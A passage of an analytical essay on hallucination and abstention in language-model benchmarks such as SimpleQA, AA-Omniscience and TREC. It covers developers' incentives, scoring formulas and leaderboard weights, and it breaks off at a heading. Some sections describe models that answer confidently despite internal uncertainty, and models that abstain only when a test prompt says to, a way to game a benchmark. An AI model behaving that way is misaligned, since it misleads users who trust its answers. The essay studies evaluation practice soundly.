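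Kirichenko and colleagues also tested the versions of Tülu 3 that its developers published after each stage of post-training. Training on example responses and on human preferences improved abstention in most kinds of question, though not where the context lacked a necessary detail. The final stage rewarded answers that a program could verify as correct, and abstention got worse. That reward resembles accuracy-only scoring, so the result is relevant to benchmarks, although it concerns training rather than leaderboards.

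Two pairs of models are a small sample, and both are now old. Later work mostly points the same way:

- Tsvilodub and colleagues compared reasoning and ordinary versions of models from six families, with a prompt warning that information might be missing. Every reasoning model was worse at abstaining than at answering, and the gap was wider than in the ordinary versions. Part of the difference may come from reasoning models being better at answering.
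- *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested whether models that control robots would decline impossible or ambiguous instructions. GPT 5.4 abstained less at higher reasoning levels.
- *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) found that asking four models to reason step by step lowered the accuracy of existing abstention methods by an average of 2.6%, a much smaller effect.

*When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* reports more mixed results, with slight gains from reasoning in small models and declines in larger ones. Kirichenko and colleagues also got mixed results when they varied the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1.

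These findings don't contradict the progress on SimpleQA, because the tests mostly measure different skills. A model can learn to abstain when asked for an obscure date it can't recall and still fail to detect that a question omits the dog's weight. In some of the failures, models also seem to detect the problem but answer anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues found expressions of uncertainty in the reasoning of models that went on to give definite answers. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that models needed at most about a quarter of their reasoning to identify what was missing.

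Tsvilodub and colleagues then repaired much of the damage by changing the training reward. They rewarded correct outcomes and penalized reasoning that continued after the model had worked out whether it had enough information. Abstention improved by 14.7% on average in the small models they trained. The models also kept their ability to answer and produced 44% less reasoning. The training and test questions came from the same two benchmarks, so the improvement may be smaller on other benchmarks. A developer could adopt this reward without any change by benchmark maintainers.

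Ravikumar accepts that post-training helps when a model detects its own uncertainty, but conjectures that it doesn't help when a model is confident in a wrong answer. He says he would stop calling benchmark reform necessary if post-training alone brought errors below 10% on a suitable abstention test. None of the work described here has met that condition, but it is clearly possible to improve abstention without changing the scoring. The difficulty for developers is that better abstention can lower a model's score, as it did for GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA.

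## The case that competition stops anyone from switching first

Accuracy-only scoring could survive even if nobody preferred it, because developers and maintainers may each have good reason not to change first. A developer whose model abstains more than its competitors' models loses ground on every accuracy leaderboard. If a maintainer penalizes errors, developers may quote another benchmark instead.

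OpenAI holds a version of this view. Its summary, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argues that accuracy-only scoreboards dominate leaderboards and model cards (the documents developers publish with new models), which motivates developers to build models that guess. IBM also develops language models, and one of its engineers, Chris Hay, said on a podcast that external benchmarks push companies to maximize accuracy even if hallucinations increase, according to IBM Think. Both companies have an interest in this explanation, since it shifts part of the blame for their models' errors to the people who write the tests. Their motives are hard to check, but Kalai and colleagues measured how much accuracy a developer loses by making its model more cautious.

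### Answering twice and comparing

In February 2026 they put all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to four leading models, with and without a simple technique for reducing errors. The model answers each question twice, independently, then reads both answers and judges whether they agree. If they agree, it gives the first answer; otherwise it replies "I don't know". The technique relies on models repeating what they know and varying their guesses. Wei and colleagues had already found evidence of this by asking models the same questions 100 times. The more often a model repeated an answer, the more likely the answer was to be right.

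The table shows the results under a closed rubric, before and after the mitigation. The figures for wrong answers and those in the last column are approximate because they are calculated from rounded scores.

| Model | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Net score | Penalty above which the mitigation pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 | 43 → 52 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 | 5 → 28 | 0.23 |
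| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 | 2 → 21 | 0.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 | 7 → 14 | 0.30 |

All four models lost accuracy and gained net score. Accuracy was bound to fall because the technique only withholds answers and can't correct wrong ones. GPT-5's correct answers fell by 7 points and its wrong answers by 30, so only about a fifth of the answers it withheld were right. For Gemini 3 Pro, the share was about a third. Claude Opus 4.5 lost the least accuracy, probably because it already left a third of the questions unanswered.

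Kalai and colleagues then repeated the test with open rubrics.

| Model | Score with no penalty | Score at L = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 73 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 50 → 51 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 51 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46 → 47 | 14 → 17 |

The mitigation now raised every score, including at penalties of 3 and 9. With no penalty, the question told the model to make its best guess, so when its two answers disagreed, it picked the better one instead of abstaining. The gains of one or two points in that column come from the second attempt and don't show that caution improves accuracy. At L = 1, the gains for GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 were smaller than under the closed rubric, because models that are told about a penalty already withhold some of their doubtful answers.

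This is one experiment on one benchmark of short factual questions, with every model at default settings. Kalai and colleagues chose the mitigation because it was simple, and better techniques might lose less accuracy. Their ties to OpenAI also matter, because the company made one of the tested models and the model that graded the answers. The mitigation also calls the model three times per question, so a developer might reject it as too expensive under any scoring rule.

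### Two developers on one leaderboard

Suppose developers A and B have models that both perform as GPT-5 did, and each must decide whether to adopt the mitigation. Each cares about its lead over the other on the leaderboard. Each also gains something from selling a model that makes fewer errors, such as more satisfied customers. Call this gain b and measure it in leaderboard points. When the leaderboard ranks models by accuracy, adopting the mitigation costs 7 points, and the payoffs are:

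| | B leaves its model alone | B adopts the mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| **A leaves its model alone** | A gets 0, B gets 0 | A gets 7, B gets b − 7 |
| **A adopts the mitigation** | A gets b − 7, B gets 7 | A gets b, B gets b |

If b is 4, A does 3 points better by leaving its model alone, whatever B does, and B is in the same position. Both therefore do nothing and get 0, although each would get 4 if they adopted the mitigation together. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it can happen even if neither developer believes that accuracy is a good metric.

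If the leaderboard switches to the net score, the mitigation raises a model's score from 5 to 28. A developer then gains 23 points plus b by adopting it, whatever the other developer does, so both adopt it without needing an agreement, even if b is zero. With a penalty of L, the mitigation changes the score by 30L − 7 points, so a maintainer can reverse the incentive with any penalty above about 0.23.

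Telling models to guess also changes the payoffs. A model that abstains in ordinary use will then answer on the test, so the 7-point loss disappears and A adopts the mitigation whenever b is greater than zero. Epoch AI made this change to its own runs of Google's revised SimpleQA in August 2026. According to Epoch's page *SimpleQA Verified*, Claude Haiku 4.5 had declined 82% of the questions under the old prompt and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2%. Epoch tried nine instructions on 12 models and chose one that begins "This is a guessing game, not a test." Among the models it reran, the average share of unanswered questions fell from 15% to under 1%. Cautious models no longer lose accuracy on Epoch's version, but they gain nothing either, so a developer that doesn't care about errors still has no reason to reduce them.

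The game's weak point is b, which nobody has measured. If b is more than 7, A adopts the mitigation alone and there is no dilemma. The accuracy lost also differs between models, from 3 points for Claude Opus 4.5 to 13 for Grok 4. And developers may care more about their place on the leaderboard than their exact score. On SimpleQA, Gemini 3 Pro would have stayed first after adopting the mitigation alone, and Claude Opus 4.5 would have stayed last. Only the other two would have lost a place: GPT-5 would have dropped from a tie for second to third, and Grok 4 from the same tie to last, a point behind Claude. But on a test where the top models are a point apart, almost any loss of accuracy would lower a top model's rank.

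### Why maintainers want developers to quote them

A benchmark has little influence unless developers run it and report the results, and maintainers design their benchmarks with this in mind. Jason Wei, SimpleQA's lead author, argues in *Successful language model evals* that researchers use complicated tests less and that a single-number metric is "critical". His example of a good test that failed to catch on is BIG-Bench, which he found painful to run. The Center for AI Safety, which helped create HLE, similarly advises in *Devising ML Metrics* that a benchmark is much more likely to get used if it has a single number.

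This advice counts against publishing a score for every threshold, but it doesn't favour accuracy over the net score, which is also a single number. A maintainer who wants to be quoted also has to consider which number developers will like.

Launch announcements can bring a benchmark a lot of publicity. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, The Independent named the benchmark HLE in its headline, *New Google AI posts top marks in 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (2025). Google chose which results to announce, and a company can leave out a benchmark on which its model does badly. If a maintainer adds an error penalty and every score drops, developers may quote a different test.

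But low scores don't seem to put developers off. Google announced scores of 37.5% on HLE and 23.4% on a mathematics test called MathArena Apex because both were the best results so far. In *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, shash42 says that benchmark creators often hear that they should make scores as low as possible at launch, and cites advice from Ofir Press, a co-creator of SWE-bench. Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #2* (2026) features ProgramBench, which requires models to rebuild real software from scratch. Every leading model scored 0% on it at launch.

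Removing faulty questions had made *SimpleQA Verified* easier, so Google dropped 73 of the remaining questions to make it harder and give developers more room to improve. This lowered the score of Google's own Gemini 2.5 Pro from 58.4 to 55.6.

Developers appear to care more about beating other models than about how high their scores are. Any scoring rule puts some model first, and that model's developer has a reason to quote the result. A maintainer who adds a penalty for wrong answers would therefore lose some developers' attention and gain others'. Negative scores might be an exception, since a leading score of −5 is hard to advertise, but giving credit for abstentions avoids them.

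### How Google quoted SimpleQA

SimpleQA is the clearest case of developers choosing a different metric from the one its maintainers intended. Wei and colleagues wrote that an ideal model would get as many questions right as possible while not attempting those it wasn't confident about. They suggested two single-number metrics. One was an error penalty, which they thought useful to anyone willing to set a somewhat arbitrary value. The other, which they put in their results table, was the F-score. It combines the share of all questions that a model gets right with the share of its attempts that are right. If C is the percentage correct and A the percentage attempted, then, as a percentage,

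F = 200C/(100 + A).

A model gets a higher F-score if it gives the same number of correct answers in fewer attempts. Answering raises the F-score only when the probability of being right is more than half the model's current F-score, so a model with an F-score of 60% should abstain when its confidence is below 30%. The F-score therefore rewards abstention only mildly, and weak models have more reason to guess than strong ones.

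Google kept the F-score as the official metric when it published *SimpleQA Verified* in September 2025, and the choice affected the ranking. GPT-5-mini answered 17.3% of the questions correctly and o4-mini 23.0%, but GPT-5-mini had the higher F-score, 24.6 to 23.4, because it attempted only 40.4% of the questions.

Two months later Google launched Gemini 3 with a post titled *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, written by its chief executive, Pichai, and two heads of Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis and Koray Kavukcuoglu. The post described a score of 72.1% on *SimpleQA Verified* as "great progress on factual accuracy". Google DeepMind (2025) later confirmed that this was plain accuracy, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The post gave no error rate for the test but credited the model with a "high degree of reliability". The trade publication SiliconANGLE (2025) repeated the figure as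 a new standard for factual accuracy. Kavukcuoglu must have known of the benchmark, since its creators thank him as a sponsor.

The F-score is never lower than accuracy, because no model can attempt more than 100% of the questions. Google would therefore have announced the same score or a slightly higher one if it had used its own benchmark's official metric, so the arithmetic doesn't support the impression that it picked the more flattering number.

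The omitted error rate matters more. Gemini 3 Pro did not correctly answer 27.9% of the questions, and if it abstained as rarely as it did on the original SimpleQA, it gave wrong answers to nearly all of that 27.9%. A reader told that the model was wrong on more than a quarter of the questions would probably have been less impressed by the claim of reliability.

Even so, competition poorly explains why Google left out the net score. On the original SimpleQA, Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5 by 22 points on accuracy and by 38 on net score. A company that only wanted to look better than its competitors would have preferred the net score. Google may have thought 72% accuracy was more impressive than a net score in the forties, or it may just have followed the convention of quoting accuracy.

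Other organizations treat *SimpleQA Verified* differently. *Thomson* (2026), a report on a newer model, lists the F-score as its metric for the benchmark and notes that it makes abstention "neither free nor fatal". Epoch replaced the F-score with accuracy because it considers accuracy easier to interpret, though it also says that declining to answer is better than answering wrongly. Epoch tests models but doesn't sell them, so its decision shows that at least one influential organization prefers accuracy for reasons unrelated to competition between developers.

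### Money and access

Maintainers could also keep accuracy-only scoring because they depend on developers for money or access to models. The two versions of SimpleQA are a useful test of this explanation, because OpenAI made one and Google made the other. Both companies could easily have chosen accuracy-only scoring, but they chose a metric that rewards abstaining, and Google did so even though its models rarely abstained.

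Google's ownership did affect the content of *SimpleQA Verified*. Its creators removed 809 questions, about 30% of those left at that stage, because the questions relied on websites whose publishers had restricted how Google, OpenAI or Anthropic could use their pages. This was the largest cut after the initial removal of duplicate sources, and the reason for it was unrelated to measurement. So an owner's wider interests can shape a benchmark, but this is not evidence that a funder has ever asked a maintainer to keep accuracy-only scoring.

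Developers can do little to block tests of released models by withholding access. Kalai and colleagues reached models from four companies through OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many models, and Epoch runs *SimpleQA Verified* itself so that it can choose which models to include. But a maintainer who wants a score ready on launch day needs the developer's help, because the model isn't public beforehand. Developers have the most influence over maintainers at this point, since benchmarks also get much of their publicity from launch announcements.

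### Developers that became cautious alone

Several leading developers have released models that abstain often while leaderboards rank by accuracy, so competition doesn't prevent developers from making their models more cautious. On *SimpleQA Verified*, Claude Opus 4 attempted only 35.5% of the questions and GPT-5-mini 40.4%. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined so many questions under Epoch's old prompt that its accuracy can't have been above 18%.

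Anthropic and OpenAI, which released these models, may have thought the loss unimportant because buyers care more about other tests. SimpleQA asks for obscure facts, so a company choosing a programming assistant has little reason to look at it. Developers might be much less willing to give up points on a coding or mathematics test. OpenAI's models partly fit this explanation, since GPT-5, the flagship that people compare with other companies' models, attempted 94.6% of the questions, while the smaller GPT-5-mini attempted fewer than half. But Claude Opus 4 was also a flagship, and it abstained on nearly two-thirds.

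Developers have also published unflattering accuracy figures. When OpenAI compared GPT-5-mini with o4-mini, it published such a figure alongside the newer model's lower error rate. A company can therefore limit the damage from low accuracy by publishing a second number, and Anthropic already reports a net score for some of its models. These cases suggest that competition penalizes caution but doesn't rule it out, or in the terms of the game, that b is sometimes larger than the points lost.

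### What competition would predict

The other arguments for keeping accuracy apply equally to every developer. If competition is the main obstacle, a developer's position should depend on how its own models rank. Companies whose models often abstain would publish error rates and call for penalties for wrong answers, companies whose models guess would quote accuracy, and a company would change its position when its models changed. OpenAI's publication of error rates fits this prediction. Google's use of accuracy doesn't, because Gemini 3 Pro had a larger lead on net score than on accuracy.

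Competition should also matter most where the leading models have similar scores. A developer with a large lead can lose a few points and still rank first, so it should be among the first to make its model more cautious. Google had such a lead on SimpleQA, but its next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, still declined only 2% of the questions on Epoch's old prompt.

New benchmarks offer another way to test this explanation. If comparability with earlier results were the main obstacle, maintainers would be free to penalize errors on a benchmark that has no earlier results. If unreliable grading were the main obstacle, they would penalize errors wherever the grader can identify abstentions. If competition were the main obstacle, developers would keep quoting accuracy in both cases, as Google did for a two-month-old benchmark whose grader already labelled abstentions. But habit alone would have the same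 result, so Google's example doesn't show whether competition or habit was responsible.

If a major leaderboard started to penalize errors, developers' response would help show whether they quote accuracy out of habit or because of competition. Developers acting out of habit may ignore the new score. If competition has kept them from reducing errors, those whose models guess most should start doing so soon after the change, even if they still consider accuracy the better measure.

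## Whether scoring abstention on a major leaderboard changes what developers do

Artificial Analysis's composite Intelligence Index offers a test of that prediction, because it began counting hallucinations in January 2026. Google's next flagship gave far fewer wrong answers. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 guessed more than GPT-5.1, and Anthropic's flagships now answer many questions that their predecessors would not have answered.

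### What AA-Omniscience tests

Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience, the test behind the change, on 16 November 2025 with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. A program built on a language model wrote the questions from authoritative publications and discarded any that were ambiguous or too easy. Each question has a short, exact answer, such as the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. Models answer from memory, without search tools. Jackson and colleagues instruct them to answer only if they are confident, and add that abstaining is better than being wrong.

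The headline metric is the net score, on a scale from −100 to 100. Claude 4.1 Opus led at launch with 4.8, and only GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 also scored above zero. A program that never answers would have scored zero and come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but consider it unimportant in practice, because every model attempted at least 42% of the questions and all but one attempted at least 65%.

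The benchmark was meant partly to change developers' behaviour. In their launch post, Jackson and colleagues wrote that the incentive to guess affects models "and the labs training them", and they released 600 of the questions to help developers build more factual models. They argued for penalties only in tests of knowledge, on the grounds that a model should never make up a fact, but a failed attempt at writing new software can still be useful. On that view, an index can reasonably penalize errors in one test and count only successes in the others.

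### Its weight in the Intelligence Index

The index counts accuracy and the non-hallucination rate (1 minus the hallucination rate) as separately weighted components instead of using the net score.

| Index version | In use from | Accuracy | Non-hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | January 2026 | 6.25% | 6.25% |
| 4.1 | June 2026 | 8% | 4% |
| 4.2 to 5.0.1 | September 2026 | 10% | 5% |

In June Artificial Analysis (2026) presented the new weights as part of a shift towards tests of agents. In September Artificial Analysis (2026) gave more weight to tests whose questions or solutions it keeps private, including AA-Omniscience, to make the index harder for developers to game. This doubled their share of the index to 40%. Artificial Analysis did not explain in either announcement why it made accuracy count twice as much as non-hallucination.

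The penalty affected the ranking from the start. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.2 led version 4.0 with 50 points, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 49 and Gemini 3 Pro with 48. VentureBeat reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 54% for accuracy on AA-Omniscience, with an 88% hallucination rate, compared with 43% and 58% for Claude Opus 4.5. If version 4.0 combined the components as the current version does, these results earned Claude about 5.3 index points and Gemini about 4.1. If the whole 12.5% had gone to accuracy, Claude would have earned 5.4 and Gemini 6.8, putting Gemini ahead of Claude overall.

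Most of the index still gives no credit for abstaining. HLE-Diamond, a refined selection of HLE questions with a weight of 10%, counts only correct answers. AA-Briefcase, a set of office projects with a weight of 15%, lets an agent abandon a task it considers impossible and give a reason, but Artificial Analysis's published grading rules mention no credit for doing so. A developer who wants a higher index score therefore has little reason to make its model abstain, except on AA-Omniscience.

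### What the weights reward

The two components create a different incentive from the net score. Let c be the share of questions a model gets right and w the share it gets wrong. Jackson and colleagues define the hallucination rate as

h = w/(1 − c).

The denominator includes wrong answers, partially correct answers and abstentions. If accuracy c has weight A and the non-hallucination rate 1 − h has weight B, the model scores A × c + B × (1 − h).

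Now suppose the model answers one more question that it would otherwise have left blank, with probability p of being right. A wrong answer raises h. A correct answer raises c, but it also raises h a little, because the wrong answers the model has already given now make up a larger share of the questions it didn't get right. Working through both effects, answering raises the index only if

p > 1/(r(1 − c) + 1 − h), where r = A/B.

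For a model that gets 50% right and 10% wrong, h is 20%. With equal weights, as in version 4.0, its confidence threshold is 1/(0.5 + 0.8), or 77%. With the current weights it is 1/(1 + 0.8), or 56%, not far above the net score's 50%. The threshold fell to this level in June, when accuracy first counted twice as much as h.

Real models can face very different thresholds:

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Threshold, equal weights | Threshold, current weights |
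|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 88% | Above 100% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43% | 58% | About 100% | 64% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 11% | 77% | 58% |

With a threshold above 100%, the model would lower its score by answering even a question it was certain to get right. Under version 4.0, Gemini 3 Pro could have raised its index score by about 0.09 points by withholding 100 correct answers. Its accuracy would have fallen, but its wrong answers would have made up a smaller share of the larger number of questions it failed to answer correctly. A program that never answered would have earned nothing for accuracy but the full 6.25 points for non-hallucination, more than the 4.1 points Gemini 3 Pro earned from both components together.

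The current weights greatly reduce this problem but do not remove it. A model can also easily lower its hallucination rate without knowing anything. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on Jackson and colleagues' results page, at 1%. A model with that rate gets almost all of the 5 points for non-hallucination, while Claude Fable 5.1, the most accurate model on the page, got about 1.4. Putting the net score into the index would fix the threshold at 50% for every model.

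The index clearly rewarded developers, though, for training models to hallucinate less. In January, cutting a model's hallucination rate by 40 percentage points at the same accuracy would have raised its score by 2.5 index points, when two points separated first place from third.

### Error rates by developer

The next table follows three developers' flagship models. "Wrong" is the share of all questions that the model answered incorrectly, and "about" marks a figure calculated from published figures.

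| Model | Date of results | Accuracy | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Google** | | | | | |
| Gemini 3 Pro | January 2026 | 54% | about 40% | 88% | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March 2026 | 55% | about 22% | about 50% | 33 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Autumn 2026, revised test | about 59% | about 5% | 11% | 54 |
| **OpenAI** | | | | | |
| GPT-5 | November 2025 | 39% | about 49% | 81% | about −10 |
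| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 57% | about 37% | about 86% | 20 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | at most 65% | at most 21% | at most 60% | 44 |
| **Anthropic** | | | | | |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | November 2025 | 36% | about 31% | 48% | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | January 2026 | 43% | about 33% | 58% | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 46% | about 32% | about 60% | 14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 67% | about 24% | about 73% | 43 |

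(GPT-6 Astra's figures are upper limits because its accuracy was below the top three, the lowest of which was 65%.)

Google's results look most like a response to the leaderboard. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest net score in January despite a hallucination rate of 88%, because it answered so many questions correctly. Jackson and colleagues had tested Gemini 3.1 Pro by early March. It gave about 18 percentage points fewer wrong answers than Gemini 3 Pro, and its accuracy was less than a point lower. Kalai and colleagues got a similar reduction in errors by having Gemini 3 Pro answer SimpleQA questions twice and compare its answers, but its accuracy fell by ten points. Google either made the model much better at identifying questions it would get wrong, or taught it enough new facts to replace the correct answers it now withheld.

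Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists a hallucination rate of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, the lowest of any model, and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, which had the highest net score. Argon's accuracy was much lower than Carbon's. Its net score was no higher than 46, the third-best result, and with a hallucination rate of 4% that means it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. For a user with a threshold of 50%, Carbon is the better model despite its higher hallucination rate.

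xAI's models followed a similar path. Grok 4 started with a hallucination rate of 64%, and by late April 2026 Jackson and colleagues reported 22% for Grok 4.20 and 17% for an updated version of it. The same reasoning about net scores shows that the updated version's accuracy was at most about 32%, against 41% for Grok 4 in March. At least part of the lower rate therefore came with a loss of correct answers, either because the model withheld them or because it knew less.

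The hallucination rate of OpenAI's models fell from 81% for GPT-5 to 51% for GPT-5.1, but was back up to about 86% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 was also the most accurate model on the April results page, at 57%, so its net score was still well above GPT-5.1's. Under the version 4.0 weights, however, it earned fewer index points from the two components, 4.4 compared with roughly 5.4 for GPT-5.1, whose accuracy was about 38%. The hallucination rate then fell again with GPT-6 Astra, to 60% at most.

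The hallucination rate of Anthropic's models rose with each flagship in the table, from 48% to about 73%. Claude 4.1 Opus gave a definite answer to about two-thirds of the questions, and Claude Fable 5.1 to about nine-tenths. But Fable gave wrong answers to only 24% of the whole test, against 31% for Opus, because it answered many more questions correctly. Fable is therefore less likely than Opus to give a false answer to a random question from the test, but more likely to give one instead of abstaining when it can't answer correctly.

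### How far the figures are comparable

Two of Artificial Analysis's grader replacements in 2026 affected this test. In October the company also replaced the test with a revised 3,000-question version that leaves out the 600 published questions and those that had become too easy. The company warns that the new scores are not directly comparable with earlier ones.

Models tested both before and after a change show roughly how much these revisions matter. Gemini 3 Pro's net score rose from 13 to 16 between January and March, and its accuracy rose by about two points. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 43 on the old questions and 46 on the new ones. Its accuracy rose by a point, and its hallucination rate fell from about 73% to 69%. Most models scored lower on the revised test, so Fable isn't typical. Still, changes of this size can't account for a fall from 88% to 50%, or from 50% to 11%. But grading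 could easily explain the small rise from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6.

### Whether the leaderboard was the cause

Some of the changes came too early to be a response to the benchmark. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 a week before Artificial Analysis announced it, so the fall from 81% to 51% must have had another cause. Anthropic had also made its models cautious before then. At the November launch, Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, 26%, though it answered only 16% of the questions correctly. Since then, Anthropic's flagships have become less cautious, even though the index has rewarded caution.

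The timing of Google's improvement fits better. Google's models guessed the most, so it had the most to gain from the new component, and it released a much more cautious flagship within about two months of version 4.0. But it had known about the benchmark for only a few months by then. It could also have been reacting to the preprint by Kalai and colleagues, to complaints from business customers or to legal risk, or it may have found a better training method. One developer's improvement isn't enough to tell which of these explanations is right.

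All developers face the same index, so a strong effect should have pushed them in the same direction. GPT-5.5 is the clearest counterexample. In June it scored 55 on version 4.1, just behind Claude Opus 4.8 at 56, which Artificial Analysis called the most intelligent available model. With the same accuracy and a hallucination rate of 50%, GPT-5.5 would have scored about 1.4 points higher, probably enough to rank first among available models. OpenAI may not have been able to cut errors without losing accuracy, or it may have thought that other improvements mattered more to buyers.

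The size of the incentive doesn't match the size of the response either. In June Artificial Analysis reduced the weight on non-hallucination from 6.25% to 4%, and has since raised it only to 5%. Google's lowest hallucination rates came after that cut. Training decisions for Gemini 4 may have predated it. Developers may also respond simply because a leaderboard counts errors, without calculating how much each one lowers their score. If so, the effect comes more from publicity than from the weights, and a separate ranking of hallucination rates might have worked just as well.

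### Caution on request

A model can also learn to abstain on the test without becoming more cautious in ordinary use. AA-Omniscience's prompt states that abstaining is better than answering wrongly, an instruction users rarely give. Gemini 3.1 Pro avoided giving a wrong answer on about half of the AA-Omniscience questions it couldn't answer correctly. Epoch found that the same model declined only 2% of the questions on *SimpleQA Verified*, where the prompt lacked that instruction. The earlier Gemini 3 Pro had failed to answer 28% of those questions correctly. Unless Gemini 3.1 Pro could answer nearly all of the ones Gemini 3 Pro missed, it was still guessing on most of the questions it couldn't answer correctly.

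The two tests contain different questions, and a model may abstain more reliably when it lacks knowledge of tax law than when it lacks a minor politician's birthday. But the gap is large enough to suggest that Google had trained the model to follow an instruction about caution more than it had changed the model's default behaviour. This helps a hospital or law firm that writes such an instruction into its system prompt, but does little for someone who types a question into a chatbot and trusts the answer.

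It also suits a developer that wants a high score on the whole index. A model that abstains only when told that errors are worse can earn the non-hallucination points on AA-Omniscience and keep guessing on HLE-Diamond, where a lucky guess gets full credit. The developer then no longer has to trade accuracy-only scores against abstention-aware ones, but users miss much of the benefit that the penalty was supposed to bring.

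### What developers publish

Some developers now track errors separately in their own reports. Anthropic has included net scores in its system cards since Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, a month after Artificial Analysis added hallucinations to its index, so the leaderboard may have encouraged the practice. It can't have prompted OpenAI to start reporting error and abstention rates, because OpenAI published them for GPT-5-mini and o4-mini before AA-Omniscience existed.

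Publishing a score is weaker evidence of a leaderboard's influence on a developer than changing a model would be. The net score is also the more favourable measure for Anthropic, whose flagships rose from 5 to 43 on AA-Omniscience's net score while their hallucination rate got worse. The net score is still a reasonable choice because it reflects both a model's knowledge and how often it gives wrong answers, but a reader who sees only that score would not learn that the newer models abstain much less.

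### Data that could separate the causes

If developers are responding to the leaderboard, their models' caution should increase more on AA-Omniscience than on HLE-Diamond, which is also in the index but gives no credit for abstaining. If the cause is customers, lawsuits, or training that has made models better at recognizing ignorance in general, caution should increase on both. Artificial Analysis could check this without rerunning any models. Under its HLE grading prompt, the grader records "None" when a response contains no final answer, so the company could count those records for each developer's successive models. The count would understate caution, because models taking HLE are prompted for an answer and a confidence every time.

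Running AA-Omniscience's questions without the instruction about abstaining would be a more direct test. If a developer had trained for the benchmark, its models' results would differ greatly between the two prompts, and the difference would grow with each new model. A developer responding to customers would have reason to reduce errors under both prompts, since many customers never write such an instruction.

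Comparing scores on the public and private questions can also reveal a cruder kind of adaptation, training on the test questions themselves. When Artificial Analysis launched the revised test, it compared 86 models on the two sets and found an average difference of only 0.2 points in net score. Those models could not have trained on the newly published questions. If later models do noticeably better on the public set than on the private one, developers are probably training on it, and some of the models' improvement on the benchmark won't carry over to other questions.

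Lawsuits and customer demand should make models cautious about different subjects. A company worried about defamation suits would make its model most careful about living people, and one worried about injury suits would concentrate on medicine. Businesses that pay for a model would care more about their own fields. Artificial Analysis reports net scores for six domains, but net scores mix knowledge with caution, so the comparison would require each model's share of wrong answers and abstentions in each domain.

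An experiment would give better evidence. Artificial Analysis changes its weights for every developer at once, so there is no comparison group. It could create one by picking two of the six domains at random, announcing a year ahead that errors in them will count double, and checking whether new models become more cautious there than in the other four. Developers could answer part of the question sooner by disclosing which benchmark scores they look at when choosing between candidate versions of a model, and whether they have ever rejected a more accurate version because it gave more wrong answers.

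## Whether earlier tests that penalized wrong answers kept doing so

Artificial Analysis has counted hallucinations in its index only since January 2026, too recently to show whether such a rule lasts. Some older tests kept similar rules and others dropped them. In machine question answering, one large evaluation used a score that rewarded well-judged confidence as its main measure for one year, while a popular reading test still gives credit for abstaining. In education, the College Board removed the penalty for wrong answers from two major American exams, but India's engineering entrance exam still deducts marks for them.

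### A confidence score that lasted one year

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs TREC, a series of evaluations in which research groups test their systems on the same tasks. In its question-answering track, systems searched a collection of documents for answers. At first they could return five text snippets per question, and their score depended on how high they ranked the first correct one. The rules changed in 2002, according to Voorhees's *Overview of the TREC 2002 Question Answering Track*. Systems had to return only the exact answer, and a new measure, the confidence-weighted score, tested whether they could recognize when they had found a correct answer.

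Each system gave one answer per question and listed its answers from most to least confident. If C₁ is the number of correct answers in the first place on the list, C₂ the number in the first two places, and so on for n questions, the score is

(C₁/1 + C₂/2 + … + Cₙ/n)/n.

Suppose a system answers four questions and gets two right. If it lists the two right answers first, it scores (1 + 1 + 2/3 + 2/4)/4, or 0.79. If it lists the two wrong answers first, it scores (0 + 0 + 1/3 + 2/4)/4, or 0.21. Its accuracy is 50% either way. An error near the top of the list reduces every later term, so confident errors lower the score the most.

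This score doesn't require anyone to choose a penalty, but it also gives a system no reason to abstain. A system can put its least confident guesses at the end of the list, where a wrong answer does no more harm than a blank and a correct one adds a little to the score. A less accurate system can also outscore a more accurate one. On a long test, a system that gets 30% right and puts all its correct answers first scores about 0.66, while one that gets 60% right and orders its answers at random averages 0.60.

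NIST replaced the measure the next year. Voorhees's *Overview of the TREC 2003 Question Answering Track* describes two tasks. One counted the snippets that contained a correct answer, which is accuracy-only scoring. The other scored short-fact, list and definition questions separately and combined the results. The 2004 track used a weighted average of separate scores for each series of questions, according to Voorhees's *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track*.

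The new question types may have contributed to the change. The confidence-weighted score works only if every response is either right or wrong, but a list can be half complete and a definition can cover only some of the important facts. NIST could still have used the score for the short factual questions, so the new question types don't fully explain why the score disappeared.

The 2003 track did reward one kind of abstention. NIST's *2003 QA Main Task* page lists 30 questions with no known answer in the documents, for which "NIL" counted as correct.

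### c@1, an extension of accuracy

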